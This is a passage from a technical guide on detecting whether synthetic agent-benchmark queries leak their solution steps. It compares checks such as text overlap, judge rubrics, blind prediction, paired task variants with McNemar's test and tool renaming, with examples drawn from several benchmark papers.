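A query can also be compared with a tool's description, which contains more text than its name. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools from more than 30 datasets to test how well search models find the right tools. The ROUGE-L overlap between queries and the documentation of their target tools was 0.06 on a scale from 0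 to 1, compared with 0.27 for MTEB, a standard collection of search tasks.

This suggests that queries don't usually copy tool descriptions, but it is weak evidence that they don't leak the solution path. ROUGE-L also depends on length. The average query had 47 tokens and the average tool document 175, so even a query copied entirely from a document would score only about 0.42 at those lengths in the usual version of ROUGE-L. A long query with a single revealing phrase would score far lower.

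Embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, can catch paraphrases. A developer can rank all the tools by their similarity to the query and check how high the tools in the reference trace appear. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of search put the right tool in the top three results for 97.1% of queries. The best model that Shi and colleagues describe scored only 33.8 out of 100 on a measure of ranking quality, but it had to search tens of thousands of tools.

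Neither result shows how often queries leak, since a question about tomorrow's weather will naturally resemble the description of a weather tool. It is more informative to compare how the tools rank for the query and for a goal-level version of it. In the ticket example, buy_tickets should rank high for both versions, while get_zipcode should rank higher when the query mentions zip codes.

Similarity scores depend little on order, so they would mostly miss a query that reveals which step comes first. A single embedding for a long request like the hiking query also blends ten demands. Scoring each sentence separately would reduce this blending.

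### What general quality metrics miss

Metrics for the quality of synthetic data don't necessarily detect leaks. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) provides a broad set of such metrics for agent data. They cover validity (whether the tool calls or final output accomplish the task), fidelity (how closely the synthetic data resemble real data) and diversity, but none of them checks whether a query gives away its solution.

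The three ticket queries show why. They share one reference trace, so every metric based only on tool calls would score them identically. In the validity check, a judge model assesses whether the calls accomplish what the user wants, and they do in all three cases.

Leaks could show up indirectly when SynAE compares how often agents succeed on real and synthetic tasks, since leaking queries would probably make the synthetic tasks easier. But shorter or simpler tasks would have the same effect, and the metric can't separate these causes. Another metric checks whether agents rank in the same order on both sets. The experiments used three agents, so without ties the rank correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), which is too coarse to show a small distortion.

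SynAE could be adapted to look for leaks because developers can choose which attributes of the instructions it compares. One attribute could be the share of reference calls that each query describes. If real users' queries described 20% of the calls and synthetic queries described 60%, the synthetic queries would be revealing too much. This check would require real data for comparison, and a person or a judge model would have to count the calls described.

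### A judge with a leak rubric

A language model can recognize a described step, such as a zip code lookup, in almost any wording, but existing judges mostly rate other qualities of a task. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria et al., 2025) used a judge to filter tasks for a training dataset of 1.5 million trajectories. The judge rates each task from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including the difficulty of selecting the right tools, the realism of the scenario and the quality of the question, which covers clarity and specificity. A query that describes its steps should get a lower rating for tool selection difficulty, but so should any task with only a few tools to choose from. Describing the steps could also raise the rating for question quality by making the query clearer.

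A judge that looks for leaks should assess individual phrases instead of rating the whole query. It needs the tool documentation, the reference trace and the grading rule. For each suspect phrase, it should answer four questions:

- What are the exact words, and which call do they point to?
- Would the grader accept the same outcomes without them?
- Would this user want what they ask for if no tool supplied it?
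- Do other words in the query point to the same call?

The last question is meant for queries like the easy ticket query, which mentions the zip codes twice. With exact quotations, a person can check the verdict quickly, and a script can delete the quoted words to produce a cleaner query.

Hindsight is probably the main source of error. A judge that has seen get_zipcode in the trace may treat any mention of a city as a hint. Hiding the trace would prevent this, but the judge would then have to guess which steps the query should not reveal.

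Judges can also be sensitive to how a question is worded. *Quality Matters* (2024) compared ChatGPT's assessments of synthetic tool-use data with human annotations. When asked directly about the specificity of instructions, ChatGPT matched the human annotations only 54% of the time, while other prompts did better. Current models are much stronger, but a new rubric still needs testing. SynAE's judge, a small Mistral model, answered the simpler question of whether the calls and outputs fulfilled the task. On 100 samples, its agreement with people was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

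To test a leak judge, developers can plant leaks in clean queries, then count how many it finds and how many clean queries it flags by mistake. In an invented example, a judge finds 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 15% of clean queries. If 30% of 1,000 queries leak, it flags 240 leaking queries and 105 clean ones, 34.5% of the total. The developers can work back to the true share:

(0.345 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.30

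If only 5% of the queries leaked, the same judge would flag 40 leaking queries and about 143 clean ones. Nearly four in five flags would be false, so developers who deleted every flagged phrase would mostly damage clean queries.

### Harder than what?

Comparing two queries is often easier than rating one. HardGen used GPT-4o to compare 400 pairs of queries from each of three generators, and the model more often judged the query written from the advanced tool to be harder.

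Three of the paper's authors, all PhD students, then annotated the pairs again. When two annotations differed, a third decided. They judged that query harder in 218, 237 and 271 pairs, while GPT-4o did so in 223, 241 and 275. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 86% to 95% of the time. Hao and colleagues do not mention whether the annotators knew which query was which.

If the two ways of writing queries were equally good, the count would fall between about 180 and 220 in 95% of such experiments. For the generator HardGen uses, GPT-4o's count of 223 is just outside that range and the human count of 218 is just inside it. The advantage is clearer for the two larger generators.

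Even a clear win wouldn't show that the harder queries were free of leaks. If GPT-4o compared the ticket query that names both tools with the one that describes the zip code lookup, it should correctly judge the second to be harder, but that query still reveals the whole order of the steps. A query that left out the destination could also win, although the task would no longer have a correct answer.

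The agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators doesn't show whether queries leak the solution path, because both made the same comparison. A leak check should compare each query with a goal-level version that has the same constraints and values. If judges regularly found the goal-level version harder, the original query would probably be leaking.

### Blind prediction

In a blind-prediction check, a model reads the query and the tool documentation and, without calling any tools, predicts which tools the solution uses and in what order. Accurate predictions show that the path is easy to work out, but a capable model may have worked it out from the goal alone. The check therefore also needs predictions made from a bare statement of the goal, for comparison.

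Researchers have tested other language benchmarks by giving models only part of the input. If a model can tell whether one sentence contradicts another after reading only one of them, the wording must reveal the answer. The model's score in those tests can be compared with chance. But part of an agent's path can legitimately be inferred from its goal, so predictions of the path from the query have to be compared with predictions from the goal alone.

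For the ticket task, the check would go like this:

1. Someone who has not seen the trace writes the goal statement. It keeps both city names and any other requirement, such as a maximum fare. Here it would be much the same as the hard query.
2. A model receives this statement and the documentation of every tool the agent would have, including irrelevant ones. It predicts a sequence of tool names, without arguments, since it can't know the zip codes. The developers repeat this 20 times.
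3. The developers do the same with the full query, in separate conversations.
4. They compare each prediction with the solution path, get_zipcode twice and then buy_tickets, and subtract the success rate for the goal from the success rate for the query.

Suppose the query describes the lookup, and two models give these invented results.

| Predictor | Correct from the goal | Correct from the query | Difference |
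|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 points |
| Weak model | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 70 points |

The strong model could nearly always predict the path from the goal statement alone, and the two extra correct predictions it made with the description could easily be chance. Without this comparison, its perfect score would look like proof of a serious leak. The description makes a large difference to the weak model's predictions. The predictor should therefore be about as capable as the agents that will take the benchmark. If those agents vary widely in capability, it makes sense to use several predictors.

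If predictions from the goal alone are accurate, the task may be a poor test of planning even if its wording is flawless. If predictions from the query are less accurate than those from the goal, the query may contain misleading advice, such as the instruction to keep scaling the matrix in the portfolio task.

Requiring an exact match is harsh for long paths, so developers may want to give partial credit. SynAE compares traces with a measure that would also suit this purpose. It counts the calls one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. A prediction of buy_tickets alone lacks two of the three calls and scores 1/3, while a prediction with one lookup and the purchase scores 2/3.

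This measure scores some predictions too low when steps are interchangeable. If the reference path checks park alerts, then campgrounds, then visitor centers, a prediction that swaps the first two needs two replacements and scores 1/3. A prediction with only the alerts would get the same score. Developers can avoid this by putting interchangeable calls into a standard order before scoring. A valid path through different tools would still score low, which could hide a leak if the query pointed towards that path.

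The result also depends on the goal statement. If the statement leaves out a constraint, a query that includes it will seem to leak, even though the information is necessary. If the statement presents a step as a deliverable, such as a request to report both zip codes, both versions will reveal the lookup, and comparing them won't detect the leak.

Memorization can also look like a leak. A predictor trained on a public benchmark might reproduce a memorized solution when given the original query. This would be less likely with a newly written goal statement, so predictions from the query would be better even if its wording revealed nothing. To test for this, developers can rephrase the query while keeping every step it mentions, which should reduce the effect of memorization but not of a leak. They can also use unpublished tasks.

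### Review by a second person

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) relies on people to write and check its queries. Experts wrote 1,000 tasks for 36 real servers with 220 tools. They had to word the queries conversationally, without revealing the "intended solution path". Each task took an average of 4.6 hours to write, verify and document.

The same experts chose the tools for each task and recorded a reference trace, so they knew the solution path they were supposed to hide. Other experts reviewed the tasks for correctness and solvability, and a secondary review looked for the names of tools and servers in the queries. A person can do this better than a script, because some of the benchmark's servers, such as Slack, Notion and Memory, have names that are also ordinary words, and a script might flag a query that only contains the phrase "a vague notion".

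The name review would miss a paraphrased step if the reviewers looked only for names. For example, a query that asked the agent to search the company's notes for the right table and then filter it by date could pass because it names nothing. The writing rule forbids this, and a reviewer or the later audit of a random sample might notice it. But Bandi and colleagues describe no separate check for paraphrased steps, and they don't report how many queries the name review changed.

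The query in the published example hides the solution steps fairly well. The user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on ad controls, then the date and locality of the company's most engaging ad campaign. Three of the agent's 12 tools are relevant. To find the campaign, the agent has to search Notion for the advertising database and then query that database. The user mentions an "online database" but not Notion or the search. On Scale's page for the benchmark, an older model, GLM 4.5, looks for the campaign in a different data store, finds only information about a construction company and fails the task.

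A query from the public dataset *mcp atlas* is harder to judge because it reads like a list of steps. It asks the agent to identify a recent study on cancer and machine learning, retrieve its abstract and translate the title into Spanish. The steps are in a sensible order, and one of the available tools has "translate" in its name. But by the deletion test the query leaks almost nothing, because the user wants the abstract and the Spanish title, and nobody could supply them without finding the study.

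MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, checking it against a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. A task has 4.7 such facts on average, and an agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit. Its queries therefore don't need to steer agents towards the reference trace.

The best agent in the 2026 paper passed 82.2% of the tasks, and choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of only 9.0% of the failures diagnosed in the paper. On Scale's own leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%, a difference within the margin of error. These results don't show whether the queries leak, because the agents may be good at choosing tools, or the queries may point to the right ones.

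A reviewer could look for paraphrased steps with a version of blind prediction. The reviewer would first read only the query and the tool documentation, and write down the steps that the query seems to request. Then the reviewer would compare this list with the trace, mark the words that revealed each step, and apply the deletion test. At ten minutes a task, this would take about 170 hours for all of MCP-Atlas, compared with the 4,600 hours spent creating the tasks.

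People are good at judging whether a user would want something, such as the nutrition facts for an apple and a banana in the medical query. But an expert may fill in a missing step from experience and then wrongly conclude that the wording revealed it. Reviewers may also stop noticing a phrase after seeing it in a hundred queries. If two people review the same sample separately, their disagreements will show how far the results depend on the reviewer.

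## Checks that run agents on altered tasks

A query may describe a step that every agent would have found anyway, so developers can't tell from the text alone whether the description made a difference. They can test this by running the same agent on several versions of the task and comparing the results.

### Three versions of each task

Paired variants are versions of one task that differ only in how much the query reveals. A useful set has three:

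- the released query, exactly as it appears in the benchmark
- a goal-level query for the same outcome
- a full-instruction query, which states every step in order and names the tools

For the ticket task, the full-instruction query would list the calls to make (get_zipcode twice, then buy_tickets) but should leave out the zip codes. Including them would leave the agent with fewer calls to make, so the versions would differ in more than the planning they require.

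When developers alter a task, they have to keep the agent, the environment, the tools and their documentation, the grader and the budget the same. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), two experts each chose the materials for the same workplace tasks. When agents did a task with one expert's materials instead of the other's, pass rates shifted by an average of 6.6 points, which could easily hide the effect of a leak or be mistaken for it. Developers should therefore restore the same starting state before every run.

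The budget matters because a leak often saves the agent work. If a description of the lookup saves five calls, the agent's success won't change when it has 80 calls to spare, but it might when the limit is 15. A measured gap therefore applies only to the budget used in the test.

*Instruction Agent* (2025) shows what goes wrong without these controls. Its agent received step-by-step instructions based on human demonstrations and completed 60% of 20 desktop tasks that the top agents had all failed. The instructions may well have helped a great deal, but the comparison is between different agents, and the others scored 0% because the researchers picked tasks those agents had failed. Some of them might have passed a few of the tasks on a second try without instructions.

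### Checking that the outcome is the same

The comparison is only fair if all three queries specify the same task. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives a rough test of whether a task is well specified. If two experts each wrote a grader from the description, any solution that passed one grader should pass the other.

Developers can easily adapt this to paired variants by giving each version to a different person, who lists, without seeing the other versions, the conditions that a correct result must meet. They can then check some finished results from each version against all three lists. If the list for the released query includes a ticket price under $300 and the goal-level list doesn't, the goal-level query has lost a constraint. If only the released list includes reporting both zip codes, somebody has to decide whether the user wants them.

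### A worked example

Suppose one agent attempts 200 tasks in all three versions. These results are invented.

| Version | Tasks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-level | 70 | 35% |
| Released | 94 | 47% |
| Full instructions | 110 | 55% |

Full instructions add 40 passes to the goal-level result. The released wording adds 24, or 60% of that gain.

A benchmark could reach 60% because a little over half of its queries list every step, or because nearly all of them reveal one useful step. So the figure isn't necessarily the share of queries that leak, and it can't be used as s in the earlier score formula.

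To judge whether the 24 extra passes could be chance, one has to look at individual tasks.

| | Passes as released | Fails as released |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at goal level | 56 | 14 |
| Fails at goal level | 38 | 92 |

The 148 tasks with the same result in both versions don't favor either wording. The other 52 do. If the wording made no difference, a task whose result changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and one would expect about 26 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

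(38 − 14)² / (38 + 14) = 576 / 52 ≈ 11.1

If there were no real effect, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 11.1 less than 0.1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 5 to 19 points.

Pairing makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the developers had run the two versions on separate sets of 200 tasks and got the same pass rates, the equivalent statistic would be only about 6, because one set might have contained easier tasks. Even with pairing, small leaks are hard to detect. When 52 tasks change outcome, the number changing in one direction must exceed the number changing in the other by at least 16, or 8 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

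When only a few tasks change outcome, the formula becomes unreliable and an exact calculation is better. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026), six tasks changed outcome, all in the same direction. If both directions were equally likely, the exact probability of a split that lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact test too cautious and prefer a variant called mid-p, which gives 0.016 here.

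### How firm is the 60%?

The 60% share is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Even if the gain from full instructions were known to be exactly 40 tasks, the uncertainty in the other figure, 24 tasks, means the share could be anywhere from about 26% to 94%. Developers should report an interval, which they can estimate by repeatedly resampling the 200 tasks with replacement and recalculating the share each time.

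The figure also depends on how well someone has written the full instructions. Xing and colleagues gave an agent demonstrations of 43 vaguely worded tasks in Google Slides. It passed 33 tasks without a demonstration, 37 with a flat list of steps and 39 when the same steps were grouped under subgoals. A released query that gained three tasks would have provided 75% of the benefit of the flat list but only 50% of the benefit of the grouped one. (The difference between the two formats is only two tasks, so it might be chance.)

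Sometimes there is no gain, so no share of it can be calculated. In the closest real experiment, *How GUI Agents Fail* compared concise and detailed instructions on 169 phone tasks with 11 models. Only the concise version succeeded in 229 pairs, and only the detailed one in 213. McNemar's formula gives about 0.6 for this split, far below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but each task appears 11 times, so the researchers sampled whole tasks when they calculated their intervals.

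The effect of detailed instructions varied between agents, which the average does not show. They raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 41% to 51%, lowered that of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B from 24% to 17%, and left that of GPT-5.6 Sol at 64%. Developers should therefore report the gap for each agent separately, along with a measure of effort such as the number of tool calls. In the phone experiment, detailed instructions improved coverage of the expected path by 5.0 points on tasks with more than six steps. On shorter tasks the improvement was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

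### Repeating the runs

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with the same query and tools. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Detecting a 12-point gap takes far fewer runs.

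Task results also change by chance. Suppose the wording has no effect and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. About 50 results would still change between two runs, nearly as many as the 52 in the worked example. The evidence of a leak is therefore an uneven split between passes that became failures and failures that became passes, rather than the total number of changes. Running the goal-level version twice would show how many results change by chance.

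The 14 tasks that passed only at goal level may have failed in the released run by bad luck, or because the released wording misled the agent. Running those 14 a few more times would help tell which. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which a test result was correct for two single runs but couldn't establish that the methods differed. McNemar's test on one run of each version has the same weakness.

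Different ways of combining repeated runs can give different results. Xing and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as passed if at least two runs succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, counted a task as passed only if every run succeeded, and applied McNemar's test to those outcomes. With three runs, a leak that raised a task from one success to two would change the result only under the majority rule, while a leak that raised it from two to three would change the result only under the stricter rule. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore also compared the number of successes per task, which reflects both changes.

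Running the same 200 tasks three times mostly gives a better estimate for those tasks. The resulting 600 pairs are not independent, because a query that gives away its steps does so in all three runs. To account for this, Xing and colleagues shuffled the labels of the two versions within each task and checked how often the shuffled data gave as large a difference as the real data.

### When missing information causes the gap

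An agent can also score higher with the released query than with the goal-level query because the goal-level query omits information the agent needs. If the rewrite dropped the fare limit, the agent might plan perfectly and still buy a ticket that the grader rejects. This effect can be as large as that of a leak. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' study, clearer success criteria alone raised GPT-5's success rate on desktop tasks from 57.6% to 68.1%.

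In the worked example, suppose a reviewer finds that the goal-level version left out a requirement for 20 of the 38 tasks that passed only as released. Without those 20, the split is 18 to 14 and McNemar's statistic falls from 11.1 to 0.5, so the evidence for a leak disappears. However, the reviewer has to check all 200 tasks by the same standard, preferably before anyone runs them. Checking only the 38 would remove evidence for a leak without removing any evidence against it.

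Failed runs can also help show what the agent was missing. An agent that buys the wrong ticket after looking up both zip codes probably lacked information about the goal. One that passes city names to buy_tickets and gives up has failed at the step that the released query describes. Developers can also restore the suspected missing fact without adding any steps. Bercovich recommends something similar when a reviewer and an author disagree about whether a task is underspecified. If stating the disputed fact turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the difficulty lay in a single fact that the agent didn't know. For paired variants, the added fact has to be one that the deletion test would protect. Adding "the airline needs zip codes" would also make the task easier, but only by leaking a step.

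Xing and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell whether a demonstration helps by supplying a method or by clarifying the request. Demonstrations helped on the vaguely worded tasks, but on 42 precisely worded ones the pass rate stayed between 86% and 88% with or without them. On a request to make a slide "look more professional", a demonstration shows the agent both how to edit the slide and what the user has in mind. On another task, to add contact details to a slide, the agent tried to fill a text box that didn't exist, and there the demonstration clearly supplied a method. The vague and precise tasks were also different tasks, so wording may not be the only reason the results differed.

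### HardGen without its hint

Hao and colleagues kept the queries the same but withheld the advanced tool's description, which had served as a hint to the solver. With the hint, the best of three models of about 30 billion parameters reached 89% correctness in up to three attempts. Without it, correctness was below 32%, a fourth attempt hardly helped, and only 2.5 points separated the best model from the worst.

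This is decent evidence that HardGen's queries don't all state every step. If they did, a solver could follow the query and wouldn't need the hint. If the solver completes 90% of the tasks whose queries state every step, a success rate of 32% would mean that at most 36% of the queries do so, even if it failed all the other tasks. The limit would be higher if exact matching made the solver fail many fully described tasks, for example because it chose a different but equally good argument. At a 60% completion rate, up to 53% of the queries could state every step.

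The result is much less informative about partial leaks. If the reported rates refer to whole traces, in which every call must be correct, a solver with a 68% chance of getting each call right would complete only 31% of three-call traces. A query could therefore reveal two of the three steps, and the solver could still fail most of the time.

It's also puzzling that the hint helped so much. In the ticket example, it does little more than restate the query, which can hardly account for a difference of 57 points. Other hints may contain more, such as missing requirements or even some of the steps. The hint also comes with a note that the solver should use the original tools, which suggests that one call may not be enough. If the researchers removed this note along with the hint, that may explain some of the drop.

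Hao and colleagues don't report whether the solvers received the same queries in both conditions, or which tasks changed. Stronger agents might also need the hint less, and some queries may be too vague to solve without it. Running the solver on full instructions, still without the hint, would show how much of the remaining failure comes from execution and exact matching. A person could then read the hints for the tasks that changed and mark whether each adds a requirement, a step or neither.

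### Is the task hard for the right reason?

Bercovich, who helped develop tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, warns that instructions written by language models often read as if the writer wanted the agent to succeed. Two of the tests in *Good Benchmarks* are useful alongside paired variants.

The over-specification test is for tasks that agents keep failing. The developers temporarily add hints or name the method, then check whether an agent can produce an answer that the grader accepts. If it can, the difficulty was in choosing the approach. If it still fails, the developers should check the grader. In the worked example, 90 of the 200 tasks failed even with full instructions. Some may be hard to carry out, but others may be impossible or have a faulty grader. Until the developers know why each task failed, they can't use it to tell whether the released wording leaks the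 solution path.

A grader that passes this test can still be unfair to some approaches. Bercovich calls it fair "conditional on the method". A grader that accepts only the reference trace would pass easily, because the full instructions lead the agent to that trace. It would also make leaks look more helpful than they are, because it rejects other good solutions to the goal-level query. So developers should also read some goal-level failures and check whether the user would have been happy with the result.

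The other test, which Bercovich calls "crux alignment", checks whether agents fail at the difficulty the author intended. The author should write down that difficulty before any runs. For the ticket task, it would be noticing that the purchase needs zip codes. If agents find the zip codes but fail because they format a date wrongly, a low score isn't evidence of poor planning, however well the query hides its steps. Bercovich suggests running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common.

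The same records can reveal a leak. If agents often miss the lookup with the goal-level query but never with the released one, the released wording has probably removed the intended difficulty. This difference could appear even when the overall pass rates are similar, because agents that get past the lookup may fail at a later step. Bercovich also treats a large change in pass rate after a small hint as a warning sign, though the change alone doesn't show whether the hint supplied a step or a missing requirement.

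### Hiding the tool names

Developers can also rename the tools and leave the query unchanged. If get_zipcode became fn_3d8a, the words "zip code" in a query would no longer match the tool's name. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) did this to a simulated computer system with 28 tools. One of its tasks asks about scheduled "crontab tasks", and the matching tool's normal name, list_cron_jobs, makes it easy to choose.

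Besides hiding names, however, the researchers removed the documentation, gave parameters labels such as arg_0, disguised the fields in the results and replaced the words for success and failure with random tokens. An agent could learn what a tool did only by calling it. A call with the wrong parameters returned an error that listed the right ones.

Each model attempted 20 episodes of five tasks. On average, the 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with normal tools and in 32% with scrambled ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%, but they needed three to five times as many actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25.1 actions per episode to 80.8.

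With normal names, Gemini took almost no unnecessary actions. Each task requires four tool calls and a submission, so five tasks take at least 25 actions. The names and documentation evidently made the right tools easy to choose, but this doesn't show that the queries leaked the solution path, since the goals alone may have been enough to identify those tools.

The agents needed extra actions mostly because they had a new task, finding out what the tools do. Toh and colleagues calculate that trying out all 28 tools takes 47 calls, and Gemini used about 56 extra actions. Some of the failures also reflect a lack of persistence. Whenever GPT-5.4 failed in the scrambled settings, it quit before its budget ran out. The fall from 93% to 32% therefore doesn't measure how much agents rely on matching words, and Toh and colleagues describe the scrambling as a worst case.

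A smaller change would suit leak detection better. Developers could give the tools neutral names, such as tool_17, and reword their descriptions to share as few words as possible with the query. The descriptions would stay complete, so the agent wouldn't have to discover what each tool does. Developers could then run the goal-level and released queries with both the original and the altered tools, as in this invented example.

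| Tools | Goal-level query | Released query | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names and descriptions | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| Neutral names, reworded descriptions | 34% | 37% | 3 points |

Most of the released query's 12-point advantage disappears, which suggests that it came from words the query shares with the tools. If the advantage had stayed at 12 points, it would more likely have come from the query revealing solution steps.

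This comparison needs more data than the basic experiment because it subtracts one uncertain gap from another. If both gaps are about as uncertain as the original 12-point gap, the 9-point difference between them has a standard error of about 5 points with 200 tasks, so it could still be due to chance. The difference would reach twice its standard error at about 240 tasks, and a smaller difference would need many more.

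## Hiding the steps while keeping the task clear

The easiest way to stop a query from leaking steps is to delete more of it. But developers who keep deleting until agents fail may also remove facts that determine which outcome is correct. Scores will then fall because the task is unclear, even if agents can work out the steps.

### Deleting details until agents fail

Bercovich says task writers commonly start with a prompt that works and remove words until the agent fails. The resulting task looks hard but is often trivial once the agent has the missing fact. Other writers build a task with a model and then remove parts of the solution, without any evidence that an agent could work them out from what remains.

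In the ticket task, deleting either "zip codes" or "Stonebrook" could lower the pass rate, but only the first deletion leaves the task solvable. A developer who looks only at the pass rate can't tell the two deletions apart.

Bercovich also warns against saying too much. Even human authors often tell the agent how to solve the problem when they should describe the end state. Unedited instructions from a language model tend to be verbose and over-structured, and a full page of precise requirements usually means a model wrote them and nobody checked the details. Bercovich recommends writing instructions by hand or heavily editing a model's draft, and being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary".

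Bercovich notes that when a grader rejects some reasonable approaches, tightening the instruction is usually simpler than widening the grader. Specifying a date format this way is fine, but naming a method would leak part of the solution, much as exact matching does.

### When the goal is missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with unclear requests. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

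| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

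Completion fell by an average of 57.2 points across the two versions that hide the goal. Because the goal is missing, this drop doesn't measure the effect of hiding steps. In one task, the complete request tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number with a named tool. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some restrictions but not what the user wants, and the grader still checks for a line count.

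A goal-level query, such as "How many lines are in this file? Save just the number," would fall between the two. AM-Bench has no such version, and its graders would make one hard to score. In a task about directory permissions, for example, the agent must make a particular series of five calls that ends with a validation. One run failed because it made every call except the validation. If a query left out that step, the grader could reject an agent that had set every permission correctly.

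Agents that asked for clarification got no reply, although asking is the sensible response to a request without a goal. Huang and colleagues estimate that the completion rate for requests with a missing goal would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0% if the agents that asked had then done as well as they did with the complete request.

In the last row of the table, the query omits constraints that the grader still enforces. In a scheduling task, for example, the complete request forbids opening certain protected material. The version without constraints drops the ban and even invites the agent to use any such material that "appears useful". Without the constraints, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the complete requests, but every one of those runs failed.

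Unclear requests, like leaks, can change how models rank. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete requests but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete ones.

### Agents that guess

If agents always asked about unclear tasks, developers could find the faulty ones by reading the logs. Often agents just guess.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine software operations such as deleting old branches. Each operation has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The environment and correct action stay the same across an operation's wordings, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent program, using models such as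 Claude Haiku 4.5 that are well behind today's best.

In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those where the agent took no action, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

How clearly the prompt identified the target mattered most. When the prompt named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, which fit several candidates. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents can recover from weak wording about the action if the target is unique.

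Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked one in 1.7%. Given an underspecified task, a model like DeepSeek mostly acts confidently on the wrong object, which a developer could easily mistake for poor planning. Query writers should therefore delete details that identify the target only as a last resort.

### E-Bench: a generator with more access

A developer can also state the goal in full and make the task itself harder. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the query generator access that the agent lacks. The benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. The generator, Claude Opus 4.7, can query the database directly and run code. It looks through the data, chooses a target, makes the change and then writes the request a user might have made. The agent gets only the request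 and the app's ordinary tools, so it has to find the data itself.

A rewriting step removes values that came from the database, replacing a list of song IDs, for example, with the rule that produced it. It keeps values a user would supply, such as a playlist's name. In one published example, a user asks to add every song played at least five times to a list of favorites, unless it is already there. There are 38 such songs, and the app can add only one per call. The request is one sentence long and has a single correct result, with no obvious leak of the solution steps.

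The best model, Kimi K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. When agents could also run code, the average success rate across 11 models rose from 54.6% to 63.9%. So part of the difficulty is making dozens of calls without a mistake, which is a different skill from planning.

Zheng and colleagues also have a good check for clarity. Three strong models attempt each task with the generator's level of access, and the researchers keep the task only if at least two of the models make the recorded change. They then discard tasks that a weak model solves easily, which probably removes some leaking queries too. Selecting tasks that a model fails tends to favor broken ones, but the check with strong models should already have removed most of those.

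The rewriting step hides data but can leave procedures in place. Zheng and colleagues report no test for leaked steps, and one of the requests printed in their paper includes instructions for searching calendars.

### TASTE: varied sequences and difficult users

TASTE, Keren and colleagues' generator that starts from sequences of tool names, makes tasks harder in two ways. It first varies the sequences, using a simple statistical model that predicts each tool from the previous two. The model learns from a language model's judgments of which sequences make sense. This raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7% to 86.7%. TASTE then makes the simulated user harder to deal with.

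The first version of each task is deliberately easy, with a step-by-step script for the user. In the airline example, the user asks for a list of all airports, then asks the agent to recheck the user's profile for the membership level, and later asks for direct flights between two cities. Each request matches a call in the trace, in the same order. The prompt for the task writer requires a scenario that makes any other order impossible.

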